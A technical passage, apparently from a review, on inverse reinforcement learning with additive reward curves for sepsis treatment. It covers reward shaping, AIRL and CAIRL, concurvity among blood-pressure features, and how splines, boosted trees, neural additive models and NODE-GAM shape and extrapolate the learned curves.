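Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. In the maximum entropy model, behaviour determines only the ratio of reward to temperature, r/τ, so doubling both doesn't change a doctor's choices. If one hospital's curves are steeper than another's, its doctors may care more about the measurements, or they may just choose more consistently. Rescaling a reward multiplies all its curves by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. In the sepsis simulator's reward, the penalty is 1.2 for low blood pressure and 0.8 for a low heart rate,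 and the first is 1.5 times the second at any scale.

Chang and colleagues had to scale the learned rewards before they could compare models. In simulations, they scaled each learned reward to be as close as possible to the true one. In hospital data, where nobody knows the true reward, they scaled the curves to have similar ranges across models, so similar heights on those plots do not show that the models agree.

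Constants can also move from one curve to another, as described earlier, but centring the curves settles that.

### Potential-based shaping

The next ambiguity changes the shape of the curves. Pick any bounded function Φ of the state (the potential), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over time, the additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

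Every term after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel and leave only the term for the starting state, which the doctor did not choose. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same argument works from any later hour. With random transitions, it works for each possible course of the illness, and so also on average.

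For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 when blood pressure is normal and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 1.8 when pressure becomes normal, −0.2 for each further step at normal, and −2 when it stops being normal. If a patient's pressure starts low, then becomes normal and stays there, the discounted additions sum to 1.8 − 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0, the same as for a patient whose pressure stays low. But someone reading this reward would think the doctor likes pressure to become normal and slightly dislikes it staying there.

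Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell, who also proved in 1999 that no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies under all possible transitions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the version for known transitions, in which two rewards produce the same maximum entropy behaviour, for a fixed temperature and discount factor, exactly when they differ by γE[Φ(s′)|s, a] − Φ(s) for some Φ.

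A shaped reward is adequate for imitating the expert in the same environment, but it can fail in a different one. In an example by Fu and colleagues, action a leads from a start state to state A, and action b leads to state B. Returning from A earns 1 and returning from B earns −1, so the expert always chooses a. She would do the same under a shaped reward that gave her 1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b. If the actions switch, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, then b is better under the true reward, but a is still better under the shaped one. This is a problem for the argument that goals transfer between hospitals better than rules do, since a shaped reward can contain the old hospital's rules.

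### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to remove the shaping. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the expert and a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's odds that a step came from the expert are e^f/π(a|s), where f is a learned function and π is the imitating policy. If training succeeds, the imitation is perfect and the odds are even, so f = log π(a|s). Without restrictions, f is therefore the empty explanation described earlier.

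Their solution is to split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h is a potential that absorbs the shaping. To see when this works, suppose the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and each action has one certain result. Then log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state in the maximum entropy model. Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

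g(s) − r(s) + V(s) − h(s) = γ(V(s′) − h(s′)).

The left side does not depend on s′, so V − h must be the same for all the states that s can lead to. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, V − h is a constant c, so h = V − c and g = r − (1 − γ)c. The learned g then differs from the true reward r only by a constant.

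The result needs all of these conditions:

- The true reward and g depend only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- All states are linked.
- h is flexible enough to equal the value function.
- Training reaches the optimum.

The linking condition fails for some ordinary features. If the state includes the number of hours since admission, hour 5 always leads to hour 6, so states from different hours are never linked. Age and diabetes hardly change during a stay, so patients who differ in them are not linked either. The doctor cannot affect these features, so adding any curve for them to the reward leaves her best policy unchanged. A plotted curve for age is therefore not evidence of what she wants.

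Fu and colleagues tested whether their learned rewards transfer. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one copied from the healthy robot. The learned reward g was linear, so it was additive, but each shape function was a straight line.

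### Random transitions and rewards for the next state

Patients respond unpredictably to drugs, so transitions are random. The shaping term then only needs to have the same average for every action, which is a much weaker requirement. Suppose one feature is pure noise, drawn afresh every hour, like the one Chang and colleagues added to their sepsis simulator. Any curve for this feature can be added to the reward without affecting behaviour, because no treatment changes the noise. But the noise also links states, so the linking condition can still hold. Fu and colleagues also claim that a state-only reward that fits in one linked environment gives the right policy in every other environment. This example contradicts that claim for random transitions. Their proof assumes that all possible next states have equal potential, when only the averages have to match.

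The classifier has a related difficulty. Its ideal f, log π(a|s), does not depend on the next state, but γh(s′) does. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the right quantity. Such an estimate can still be good enough to recover the true reward, as AIRL with a state-only reward did in decision problems with 16 states and randomly drawn transition matrices. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, which led to behaviour little better than random once the transitions changed. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how the environment and the policy-training method affect whether AIRL can extract a transferable reward.

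CAIRL, the version of AIRL that Chang and colleagues built, applies g to the next state. This makes less difference than one might expect. If the reward is r(s), shaping with Φ = r gives

r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) = γr(s′).

Rewarding the present state is therefore equivalent to rewarding the next state apart from the factor γ, and the curves have the same shape. The matching argument also applies to rewards on the next state. If transitions are deterministic and linked, and the true reward is r(s′), then f = g(s′) + γh(s′) − h(s) gives g = r up to a constant.

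Two details of CAIRL weaken this conclusion. First, Chang and colleagues write the shaping term as h(s′) − h(s), without γ. If this is taken literally and the expert discounts future rewards, the same matching gives g = r − (1 − γ)V plus a constant, so with γ = 0.5 half of the value function would end up in the reward curves. They also omit γ from their formula for the policy update, so this may only be simplified notation. Second, they also use a GAM for h. The value function is generally not additive, so h usually cannot equal V, and the curves in g may change to compensate.

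A curve learned from point forecasts of the next state may also misstate how much a doctor dislikes a drug with unpredictable effects. Chang and colleagues describe their reward as a GAM of the expected next measurements, but the reward for the average outcome can differ from the average reward across the possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to leave blood pressure low or high. On the simulator's scale of 0 (low), 1 (normal) and 2 (high), the average is 1, which has a reward of 0. The two possible outcomes have rewards of −1.2 and −0.6, which average −0.9.

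### What additivity adds

If two additive rewards on states explain the same behaviour, their difference is also a sum of curves, and the expected discounted total of that difference must be the same whatever the doctor does. This rules out most shaping, because treatment usually affects the total. The rewards can still differ by arbitrary curves for features the doctor cannot influence, and by combinations of curves whose effects cancel.

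Most of the work here is done by the restriction to states, and much less by additivity. Once the reward also includes a curve for the dose, shaping can be additive too. Suppose pressure falls by 5 mmHg an hour without treatment, each unit of vasopressor raises it by 10, and γ = 0.9. With Φ equal to the pressure p, and a the number of units, shaping adds

0.9(p − 5 + 10a) − p = −0.1p + 9a − 4.5.

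That is a downward slope on the pressure curve, an upward slope on the dose curve and a constant. The doctor would make the same choices without these two slopes, although a reader would take them to mean that she dislikes high pressure and enjoys giving drugs. Someone who wants a curve for a drug's side effects therefore has to set something else in advance, such as the penalty for one particular dose.

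Additivity helps where data are sparse. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained maximum entropy rewards on four demonstrations of a point moving to the centre of a square. The rewards were high only near the demonstrated paths and gave little guidance elsewhere. Their own method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the expert, and it more than doubled the success rate in difficult new settings. An additive reward can combine the effect of low blood pressure learned from some patients with the effect of a fast heart rate learned from others, even if no patient had both, as long as the two do not interact. But if no patient's pressure exceeded 180, and no treatment would have taken it there, behaviour cannot determine the curve above that.

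### Concurvity and blood pressure

Even if behaviour determined every state's total reward, the individual curves could remain uncertain. Concurvity occurs when one feature, or a function of it, is nearly a sum of functions of the others. Zhang and colleagues show that adding any multiple of that function to the feature's curve, and subtracting the same multiple of the other functions from their curves, then hardly changes the totals.

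Blood pressure is a good example. Monitors report systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat), diastolic pressure (the low point) and the average, MAP. Roughly,

MAP = (systolic + 2 × diastolic)/3.

So for any number a, adding a slope of 3a to the MAP curve, −a to the systolic curve and −2a to the diastolic curve leaves the total unchanged. The table shows this change with a = −0.03, applied to a reward that rises with MAP alone.

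| | MAP slope | Systolic slope | Diastolic slope | Reward at 120/80 | Reward at 90/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 | 3.50 |
| Altered curves | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4.67 | 3.50 |

The first row describes a doctor who wants a higher MAP. In the second row, the MAP plot slopes the other way, and a reader who saw only that plot would conclude that she wants a lower MAP. Chang and colleagues found that linear rewards learned from hospital records often contradict clinical guidelines, and concurvity is one possible reason.

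The formula for MAP is only approximate, so real data contain some information about which row is right. If a patient's measured MAP is 2 mmHg away from the formula's value, the two rewards differ by 0.18. That is small compared with the difference of 1.17 between the two patients in the table, so choosing between the rows with confidence would require many records.

Bends and jumps are more reliable than slopes. The systolic and diastolic curves can cancel a change in the MAP curve only if that change is additive in the two pressures. If the two pressures vary freely, the test with four numbers from the previous section rules out every such change except a straight line. A sudden drop below 65 mmHg on the MAP plot could therefore be real even if the overall slope is arbitrary. In practice, systolic and diastolic pressure tend to rise and fall together. The more closely they do, the more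 freely bends can also be moved between the three plots.

Rewards can have a form of concurvity that prediction models do not. Suppose the only treatment is a drug, and each dose raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg and heart rate by 5 beats a minute. Neither changes without the drug. Adding a slope of 1 to the pressure curve and −2 to the heart rate curve changes the reward by pressure minus twice the heart rate. No dose can alter that quantity, so the doctor behaves as before. If pressure and heart rate were uncorrelated across patients, the usual checks for concurvity would not detect the problem. Only a second treatment with a different ratio of effects, or a drug whose effects vary between patients, would separate the two curves.

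### Remedies for concurvity

Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary prediction, but their results apply to any sum of curves. They argue that flexible curves such as neural networks make the problem worse, because more functions can be moved from one feature's curve to another's. In one simulation, the outcome depended directly on three features, one of which was almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. Neural additive models had a test error of 0.528 with the three correct features and 0.539 when the fourth feature replaced the one close to its square. The error varied by about 0.01 between runs, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the correct set.

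In 2023, Siems and colleagues proposed a penalty that discourages correlation between the outputs of different curves. They report that it stabilizes the curves with little loss of accuracy. If two features are identical, the penalized model uses only one of them, but the choice is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues tried the penalty on two strongly correlated features with an interaction. The curves became less correlated as the penalty grew, but they still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, so it remained hard to say what each feature contributed.

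For blood pressure, a penalty of this kind might keep either MAP or systolic pressure. It seems better to let a doctor decide which measurement to include. The curve for that measurement then also reflects the doctor's preferences about the dropped ones, so its label is a little misleading, but its slope has a definite meaning.

Zhang and colleagues favour showing experts a collection of models that fit about equally well. If the shape function for MAP slopes upward in half of them and downward in the other half, a doctor can see that the data do not determine the direction. For rewards, the collection should also include models that differ by reward shaping, which retraining the same model with new random seeds may not produce.

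### Recovering a normalized reward

Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming one part of the reward. For example, they may set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes this to any rule that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy μ. If g(s) is now that fixed average, exactly one reward satisfies the rule and explains the behaviour. The method, GenPQR, finds it in three steps:

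1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s).
2. Estimate by repeated regression the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking a and then following μ, using log π(a|s) − g(s) as the reward.
3. Subtract from Q(s, a) its average under μ in that state, and add g(s).

With a single decision and no future, the second step has no effect. The doctor in the earlier example gives treatment A alone 40% of the time, B alone 40%, both 15% and neither 5%. Setting the reward for neither to zero gives log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 for each treatment alone and log(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 for both. The reward for both is lower than for either alone, a clash that an additive reward did not capture.

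In simulations, GenPQR had lower error than DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs many examples of one reference action. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions and more data, GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5 while DeepPQR's rose above 4.

GenPQR does not assume an additive reward and does not produce shape functions. Its most common normalization even conflicts with them. If a doctor's reward depends only on the patient's state, it is the same for every action, so setting it to zero for "no treatment" sets it to zero for everything. Applied to her behaviour anyway, the method would return

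γ(E[V₀(s′)|s, a] − E[V₀(s′)|s, no treatment]),

where V₀(s) is the value, under her true reward, of never treating again. That is the benefit of one treatment now if no more follow. It is interesting in itself, but it depends on the drugs as well as on her goals, and it is generally not additive.

A different normalization could avoid this, but it would require knowing the average reward in each state, perhaps from separate data on outcomes. Comparing policies in the same environment requires no normalization, because shaping changes all their values equally. The normalization does matter for other uses, such as reading the reward itself.

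### Confidence intervals for rewards

Van der Laan and colleagues add statistical inference to this approach. Flexible machine learning tends to smooth its estimates, which biases any quantity calculated from them. Their method estimates the main part of this bias and removes it, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid in large samples. In a simulation with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in a policy's estimated value from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of runs.

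They applied it to 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey. Each day, an employed person chose whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The reward for working without a visit was set at zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward on the first day of illness was −1.51 for working and seeing a doctor, 0.18 for staying home without a visit, and −1.56 for staying home and seeing a doctor. If the reward were additive, the last figure would be the sum of the other two, −1.33. The difference, −0.23, is the interaction, and its interval runs from −0.63 to 0.17. The data are therefore compatible with both an additive reward and a fairly large interaction. This result concerns two choices on one day and does not show whether preferences over a patient's measurements are additive.

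The results also depend on the discount factor, which the method takes as known. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increased the estimated reward for staying home without a visit from 0.18 to 0.86, with the same records and normalization. Anyone plotting a learned reward should therefore try several discount factors.

Part of the theory could apply to additive rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues derive intervals for the best linear fit of a normalized reward to a fixed list of features. If the features are yes-or-no indicators such as "MAP between 60 and 65", the linear fit is a GAM with step-shaped curves, and each step would get an interval. Exact concurvity, where some features are exact combinations of others, would rule this out, and near concurvity would make the intervals very wide. The steps would describe the doctor's goals only if the normalization were true. The researcher would also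 have to fix the steps in advance, whereas trees and neural networks learn the shape of a curve from the data.

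## How trees, neural networks and splines build a shape function

Differences in inductive bias are easiest to see at a threshold. Suppose a doctor's only aim is a MAP of at least 65 mmHg, so the true curve is 0 below 65 and 1 at 65 and above. A spline tends to turn this jump into a slope, while trees can reproduce it. A neural network may do either, depending on its units.

### Penalized splines

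A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots. With many knots and no restraint, it would follow every random wobble in the data, so the usual method minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for roughness. In a common version, the P-spline, the penalty is

λ Σ (θ_{k+2} − 2θ_{k+1} + θ_k)².

θ_k is roughly the curve's height at knot k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each bracket is zero when three neighbouring heights lie on a straight line, so a very large λ makes the curve a straight line and the reward linear.

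With a knot every 5 mmHg, a jump in the doctor's curve from 0 at 60 to 1 at 65 makes two brackets nonzero, 1 and −1, and adds a penalty of 2λ. A ramp that climbs by 0.25 at each of four knots has brackets of 0.25 and −0.25 and a penalty of only 0.125λ, one-sixteenth as large. Unless there are enough records near 65 to outweigh that difference, the fitted curve will be a ramp. Lowering λ allows the jump, but because the same λ applies to the whole curve, it also allows wobbles elsewhere.

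Software usually selects λ from the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) allowed each spline up to 50 knots and selected λ by generalized cross-validation, which estimates the error on observations left out of the fit.

Some spline models don't rely on this penalty. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) sum linear and cubic splines with 4, 16 and 64 knots for each feature and fit them by gradient descent. They write down the P-spline penalty but set its weight to zero, so any smoothness in their curves must come from elsewhere, such as the coarser splines and a separate penalty on large coefficients. Some of the curves bend sharply where there are no data, so a shape function built from splines is not necessarily smooth.

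### Fused lasso

The fused lasso gives each observed value of a feature its own height θ_k and penalizes the absolute differences between neighbours:

λ Σ |θ_{k+1} − θ_k|.

The jump at 65 and the ramp now both incur a penalty of λ, since the ramp's four steps of 0.25 also sum to 1. The penalty no longer favours replacing the jump with a ramp.

The penalty on absolute differences favours flat stretches. Suppose there are 10 patients at a pressure of 64 and 10 at 65, and the fit minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus this penalty. The best heights are the two group averages, each moved towards the other by λ/10 until they meet. With λ = 2, a gap of 1 between the averages shrinks to 0.6, and a gap of 0.3 disappears. A squared penalty would shrink the smaller gap without closing it. The absolute penalty therefore produces a curve with flat pieces and a few jumps, each somewhat too small.

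*Spacing Test for Fused Lasso* (2025) describes how such a curve is constant at a high λ and gains jumps one at a time as λ falls. *Fused Lasso Additive Model* (2014) applies the penalty to every curve in a GAM, partly because spline curves can be complicated and lack clear change points. It adds a second penalty that can flatten an entire curve to zero. In a reward, a flattened curve would be ambiguous, because the doctors may not care about the feature or may care too little for the improvement in fit to exceed the penalty.

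### Explainable Boosting Machines

An EBM builds its curves from small decision trees that each use one feature. Training starts with a constant and then goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the errors of the current model.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors with the first feature only, for example "MAP below 65 or not".
3. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the first feature's curve.
4. Do the same for each of the other features, then start a new cycle.

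A tree with one split produces a single step, and adding many such trees produces a step function. Each split is placed where it reduces the error most, so splits tend to fall at real thresholds. If every tree removes a tenth of the remaining error, 10 trees reproduce 65% of the doctor's jump and 44 trees reproduce 99%. Where the true function is a slope, the trees approximate it with a series of steps.

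To reduce noise, the EBM also averages trees fitted to random resamples of the data. Some of these trees split at 64 and others at 66, so the averaged jump has a few small steps around 65. Chang and colleagues stopped adding trees once 50 more had not reduced the error on held-out data, which limits the number of accidental steps in the curve.

The fixed order of features matters when two of them carry the same information. Suppose two features are identical and each tree fits a tenth of the remaining effect. The first feature's tree fits 0.1 of the effect, the second's fits 0.09, the first's next tree fits 0.081, and so on. The final curves contain 53% and 47% of the effect. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy version, which always picks the feature that reduces the error most. If one feature is even slightly better than its near-copy, the greedy version gives it almost the whole effect.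 For the same doctor, an EBM reward with both MAP and systolic pressure might therefore show two moderate curves, while a greedy one might show one tall curve and one flat one.

### Neural additive models

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network for each feature and trains all the networks together. The most common hidden unit is the ReLU, max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of a point and a sloping line on the other. A network of ReLUs produces a shape function made of connected straight segments.

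Such a network can represent a near-jump with a very steep segment, but training rarely produces one. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced inputs. They gave each input its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and drew 100 yes-or-no labels from it, so a good fit had to be jagged. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network with 1,024 ReLUs had still learned a fairly smooth curve. The problem disappeared when each training step used all the data instead of a small batch, so the smoothness came partly from the training procedure.

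Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w(x − b)),

where f is a ReLU capped at some value n. The exponential makes steep slopes easy to learn. With w = 4 the slope is about 55, and with a cap of 1 the unit climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of 0.018. If pressures from 40 to 200 mmHg are scaled to run from −1 to 1, that interval is about 1.5 mmHg wide. Training starts with w around 3 or 4, so the curves are jagged at first. Strong regularization then has to remove the jumps that the data don't support. One such technique is dropout, which switches off random units during training.

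A NAM's inductive bias therefore depends on its hidden units, since ReLUs can smooth over a real threshold and ExUs can add jumps where none exists. On intensive-care data, the two kinds had similar accuracy even though the ExU curves were jumpier, so a reader could not have used accuracy to decide which plot to trust.

Later authors have doubted the ExU. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) points out that e^w is always positive, so if b is left out, a negative input always gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the unit learns nothing from it. The paper proposes another unit, ExpDive, that learns from negative inputs. The objection is weaker for an actual ExU, which has the shift b and responds to any input above it, but a unit whose b lies above most of the data does have this problem. In their review, Zhang and colleagues cite follow-up work in which ordinary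 ReLUs did better in practice.

### Gaussian-process curves

A Gaussian process treats the whole curve as random and specifies how strongly its heights at two points are correlated. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, use a separate process for each feature, with the correlation

exp(−(x − x′)²/(2b²)).

With a width b of 20 mmHg, the curve's heights at two pressures 10 mmHg apart have a correlation of 0.88, which falls to 0.04 at 50 mmHg apart. A jump between 64 and 65 mmHg would be very improbable, so the fitted curve climbs over a distance comparable to b. A smaller width allows a steeper climb but, like a smaller λ in a spline, also allows more wobbles elsewhere.

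In practice the model approximates each curve by a sum of about 100 fixed cosine waves and learns only their weights. Learning the weights is ordinary linear or logistic regression, so it has one best solution, whereas a NAM can give different curves from different random starting points. Having one best solution does not remove concurvity.

### NODE-GAM

NODE-GAM, which supplies the reward in CAIRL, has thresholds and leaves like a decision tree but learns them by gradient descent like a neural network. Its building block is an oblivious tree, in which all splits at the same depth use the same feature and threshold. An ordinary oblivious tree of depth 2 might test whether MAP is above 60 and whether it is above 65. It has four leaves, one for each combination of results, though no patient can reach the leaf for "above 65 but not above 60".

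Gradient descent cannot train such a tree, because a small change in a threshold usually leaves every patient on the same side of it, and the choice of feature is all or nothing. In 2019 Sergei Popov and colleagues replaced the threshold and the feature choice with soft versions in a model called NODE. Chang and colleagues then turned NODE into a GAM by removing the interactions between features.

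To choose a feature, each tree learns a score for every feature, and a function called entmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Entmax resembles the softmax function common in neural networks, but it can give a weight of exactly zero. With its usual setting of α = 1.5, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 become weights of 0.64 and 0.36. The tree's input then mixes two features, which a GAM does not allow. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a number T that falls during training. At T = 0.25, the same scores give weights of 0.97 and 0.03, and at T = 0.2 or below, the weights are exactly 1 and 0. In their pseudo-code, T falls from 1 to 0.01 over 4,000 training steps, after which each tree uses exactly one feature. All depths of a tree share the same scores, so it cannot split on MAP first and on heart rate second.

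**Comparing with a threshold.** The soft version of "is MAP above 65?" is a gate called entmoid, which is entmax applied to two options. Let z = (x − b)/S, where x is the tree's input, b the threshold and S a learned width. For α = 1.5, the gate's value is

(z/4 + √(1/2 − z²/16))² for z between −2 and 2,

with exactly 0 below that range and exactly 1 above it. If b is 65 mmHg and S is 1, the gate is 0 up to 63, 0.5 at 65, and 1 from 67 on. The usual sigmoid gate of neural networks would be 0.88 at 67 and would never quite reach 1. A small S gives something close to a jump and a large S gives a ramp, so the data can choose between them.

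Each leaf has a learned value, and the tree's output is an average of these values, weighted by the gates. Wherever all the gates are at 0 or 1, the output is exactly constant. This saturation also slows learning of this threshold, because a small shift changes the output only for patients between 63 and 67, so only their data can move it.

NODE-GAM stacks its trees in two to five layers, and later trees receive the outputs of earlier ones. Without a restriction, a tree that uses MAP could take in the output of a tree that uses heart rate. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues multiply each connection by the dot product of the two trees' feature weights. Once the weights are all 0 or 1, this product is 1 if the trees use the same feature and 0 otherwise. A MAP tree in a later layer then splits on MAP plus an average of earlier outputs that depend only on MAP. A variant uses attention to learn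 how heavily to weight each earlier tree.

The model's output is an average or weighted sum of all the trees. To plot the MAP curve, Chang and colleagues take two patients who are identical except for MAP and subtract one patient's output from the other's, which cancels the contributions of all the other features.

### Why adversarial training needs gradients

In CAIRL, the imitating policy changes throughout training, so the reward, which is part of the classifier, has to keep changing too. With NODE-GAM, each round adjusts every threshold and leaf value slightly.

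An EBM adds trees and never revises the old ones. Trees fitted against an early imitation would stay in the reward after the imitation had improved. Later trees would have to cancel them, or the researcher would have to refit the entire EBM every round. This makes boosting against a changing imitation awkward, though it is possible in principle because each new tree requires only the classifier's current errors.

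The need for gradients does not by itself require trees, because NAMs, Gaussian-process curves and splines with fixed knots can also learn by gradient descent. The only other rewards Chang and colleagues tried in CAIRL were linear functions and ordinary neural networks, so the tree-like shape of its published curves was a design choice.

### Beyond the last observed value

Suppose the highest pressure in the records is 150 mmHg, and the shape function equals 0.5 there. The records don't determine the reward at 200 mmHg, so it depends on how the shape function is built.

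| Kind of curve | Continuation | Value at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM or fused lasso | Constant | 0.5 |
| NODE-GAM | Constant once all gates are at 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| NAM with ReLUs, final slope −0.01 | Straight line | 0 |
| NAM with ReLUs, final slope +0.01 | Straight line | 1 |
| NAM with one layer of capped ExUs | Constant once all units are at 0 or the cap | 0.5 |
| Natural cubic spline, final slope −0.01 or +0.01 | Straight line | 0 or 1 |
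| Gaussian process, width 20 | Fades towards 0 | About 0.02 |

These values follow from the formulas. An EBM stays constant above 150 because there are no patients there for a split to separate. The fused lasso also stays constant, because any change above 150 would increase the penalty without improving the fit. A ReLU network continues along its last segment, whose slope may depend on a few patients. An error of 0.01 in that slope changes the value at 200 by 0.5. The Gaussian-process value assumes that only the observation at 150 matters. The cosine approximation may also leave a small wave where the exact process would decay.

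Splines have no natural continuation past their boundary, so the software needs a rule for extending them. A natural spline continues as a straight line. Without a rule, the last cubic piece continues and soon becomes very large or very negative. In the model by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the spline parts stay at their last value, but each feature also has a separate linear term that continues. The tail therefore has the slope of the linear term, which can be negative even if the whole curve was rising at 150.

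A NODE-GAM curve may not be flat right from the last observation, because a gate centred at 148 with a width of 5 keeps changing until 158. Chang and colleagues also transform each feature to follow a bell curve before training, using a scikit-learn function that maps every value beyond the training range to the end of the scale. With this transformation, any of the curves in the table would be flat outside the data, even that of a ReLU network. The preparation of the inputs could therefore also explain the implausibly high reward at a systolic pressure near 200, which the CAIRL study suggests is due to the flat bias of trees.

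Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their splines lost less accuracy than boosted trees when they held out whole regions from training. This is only partly relevant to extrapolation, because those regions lay inside the range of the data, and filling a gap with data on both sides is easier than predicting beyond the last data point.

Adversarial IRL has some protection that ordinary prediction lacks, because the imitating policy can supply data in the tail. If that policy pushes pressures to 200 and the doctors' patients never get there, the classifier can learn that 200 is a sign of imitation and lower the reward there. This protection is limited in CAIRL, because Chang and colleagues simulate only one step ahead from recorded states to limit prediction errors. A program that later maximizes the finished reward over many hours could push pressures well beyond those in the classifier's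 training data.

### What a policy does with flat stretches, jumps and tails

A program that maximizes a reward responds to differences in reward, so the shape of a curve determines which changes in a feature the program tries to produce. The cases below are calculated from invented numbers. The sepsis simulator used to test CAIRL has only three blood pressure levels, so it could not be used to check the cases about tails.

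Where the curve is flat, the program has no incentive to seek out or avoid extreme pressures. If the curve stays at 0.5 above 150, a dose that brings the patient's pressure to 200 scores the same on this curve as one that brings it to 160, so the choice between them depends on the rest of the reward. A gain of 0.01 on the urine output curve would be enough for the program to let her pressure reach 200.

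A jump in a shape function concentrates effort near the jump. The doctor's true curve, for example, is 0 below 65 mmHg and 1 from 65 up. We assume that a dose raises the next pressure by 10 mmHg on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5 mmHg.

| Expected pressure without a dose | Chance of reaching 65 without it | Chance with it | Gain from the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0% | 2% | 0.02 |
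| 60 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 75 | 98% | 100% | 0.02 |

If the side effects of each dose subtract 0.1 from the reward, a program that plans one hour ahead treats only the patient at 60, even though the patient at 45 is the sickest. A program that plans further ahead would also treat the patient at 45 if repeated doses could eventually bring her to 65. It would still not treat a patient who could only reach 60, because the curve does not rise until the threshold.

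Smoothing the threshold causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a spline turned the jump into a ramp from 0 at 55 to 1 at 75. The patient at 65 already has the pressure the doctor wants, but the ramp makes another dose worth 0.5 (ignoring random variation), so the program gives it. The ramp does reward partial progress between 55 and 65, which the true curve doesn't.

A rising tail is the most dangerous of these shapes. With a slope of +0.01, every further dose adds 0.1 to the reward. If the reward subtracts 0.05 per dose, the program goes on to the highest dose available, because the pressure curve keeps rising. The gain from pressure also grows relative to the rest of the reward. At a pressure of 200, the pressure term is 0.5 higher than at 150, which is more than the 0.4 that the sepsis simulator's reward subtracts when glucose moves one level away from the middle. At 250, it is 1 higher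 than at 150. With a slope of −0.01, the program would bring the pressure back towards the recorded range.

The Gaussian process handles low pressures badly because its curve fades towards zero on both sides of the data. Suppose the lowest recorded pressure is 40, with a value of −1.2. At 20, the curve's value is about −0.73, so a patient's reward improves when her pressure falls from 40 to 20, even though she is then close to death. A curve that stayed flat below 40 would at least keep the reward at −1.2.

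### Constraints on the shape

The most direct remedy is to build what doctors already know into the shape function. A P-spline never falls if each height is at least as large as the one before it (θ_{k+1} ≥ θ_k), and the same condition works for the steps of a step curve. A ReLU network never falls if all the weights that multiply its inputs and hidden units are zero or positive. Dimitriadis and colleagues mention an existing GA2M that enforces monotonicity on selected features.

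Blood pressure needs a different rule in each range. A doctor could require the curve to rise at pressures up to 65 and not to rise at pressures above 100, which takes much less knowledge than drawing the curve herself. The rule above 100 excludes the tail with slope +0.01 but allows a flat tail. To exclude a flat tail, she would have to specify a minimum downward slope, which means writing that part of the reward by hand. Applied to MAP, the rule below 65 would also exclude the misleading downward slope that concurvity can produce.

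Constraints on a shape function can also hide faults in the data. In one set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing oxygen measurements with the average, which put a group of healthier patients at exactly that value. Chang and colleagues could see the resulting sharp drop in risk on the EBM's plot. They might have missed it if they had allowed only smooth or monotonic curves.

### Smoothing and uncertainty bands

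Averaging several models, or adding dropout, removes jumps that appear in only some of them. When the shape function is used as a reward, this makes the policy less likely to target treatment at accidental thresholds. The tail stays flat, because the average of several flat tails is flat. Heavy smoothing also brings back the ramp at 65 and the overtreatment that goes with it.

Uncertainty bands are meant to show which parts of a curve to trust. According to Zhang and colleagues, most kinds of NAM have no built-in measure of uncertainty, so researchers train a collection of models and see where their curves differ. Agarwal and colleagues draw each model's curve as a faint line in the same plot. Among the more principled versions, one applies Bayesian statistics to the networks, and another, which Condor and Pardos (2024) mention in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*,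 builds them from splines so that each parameter has its own uncertainty.

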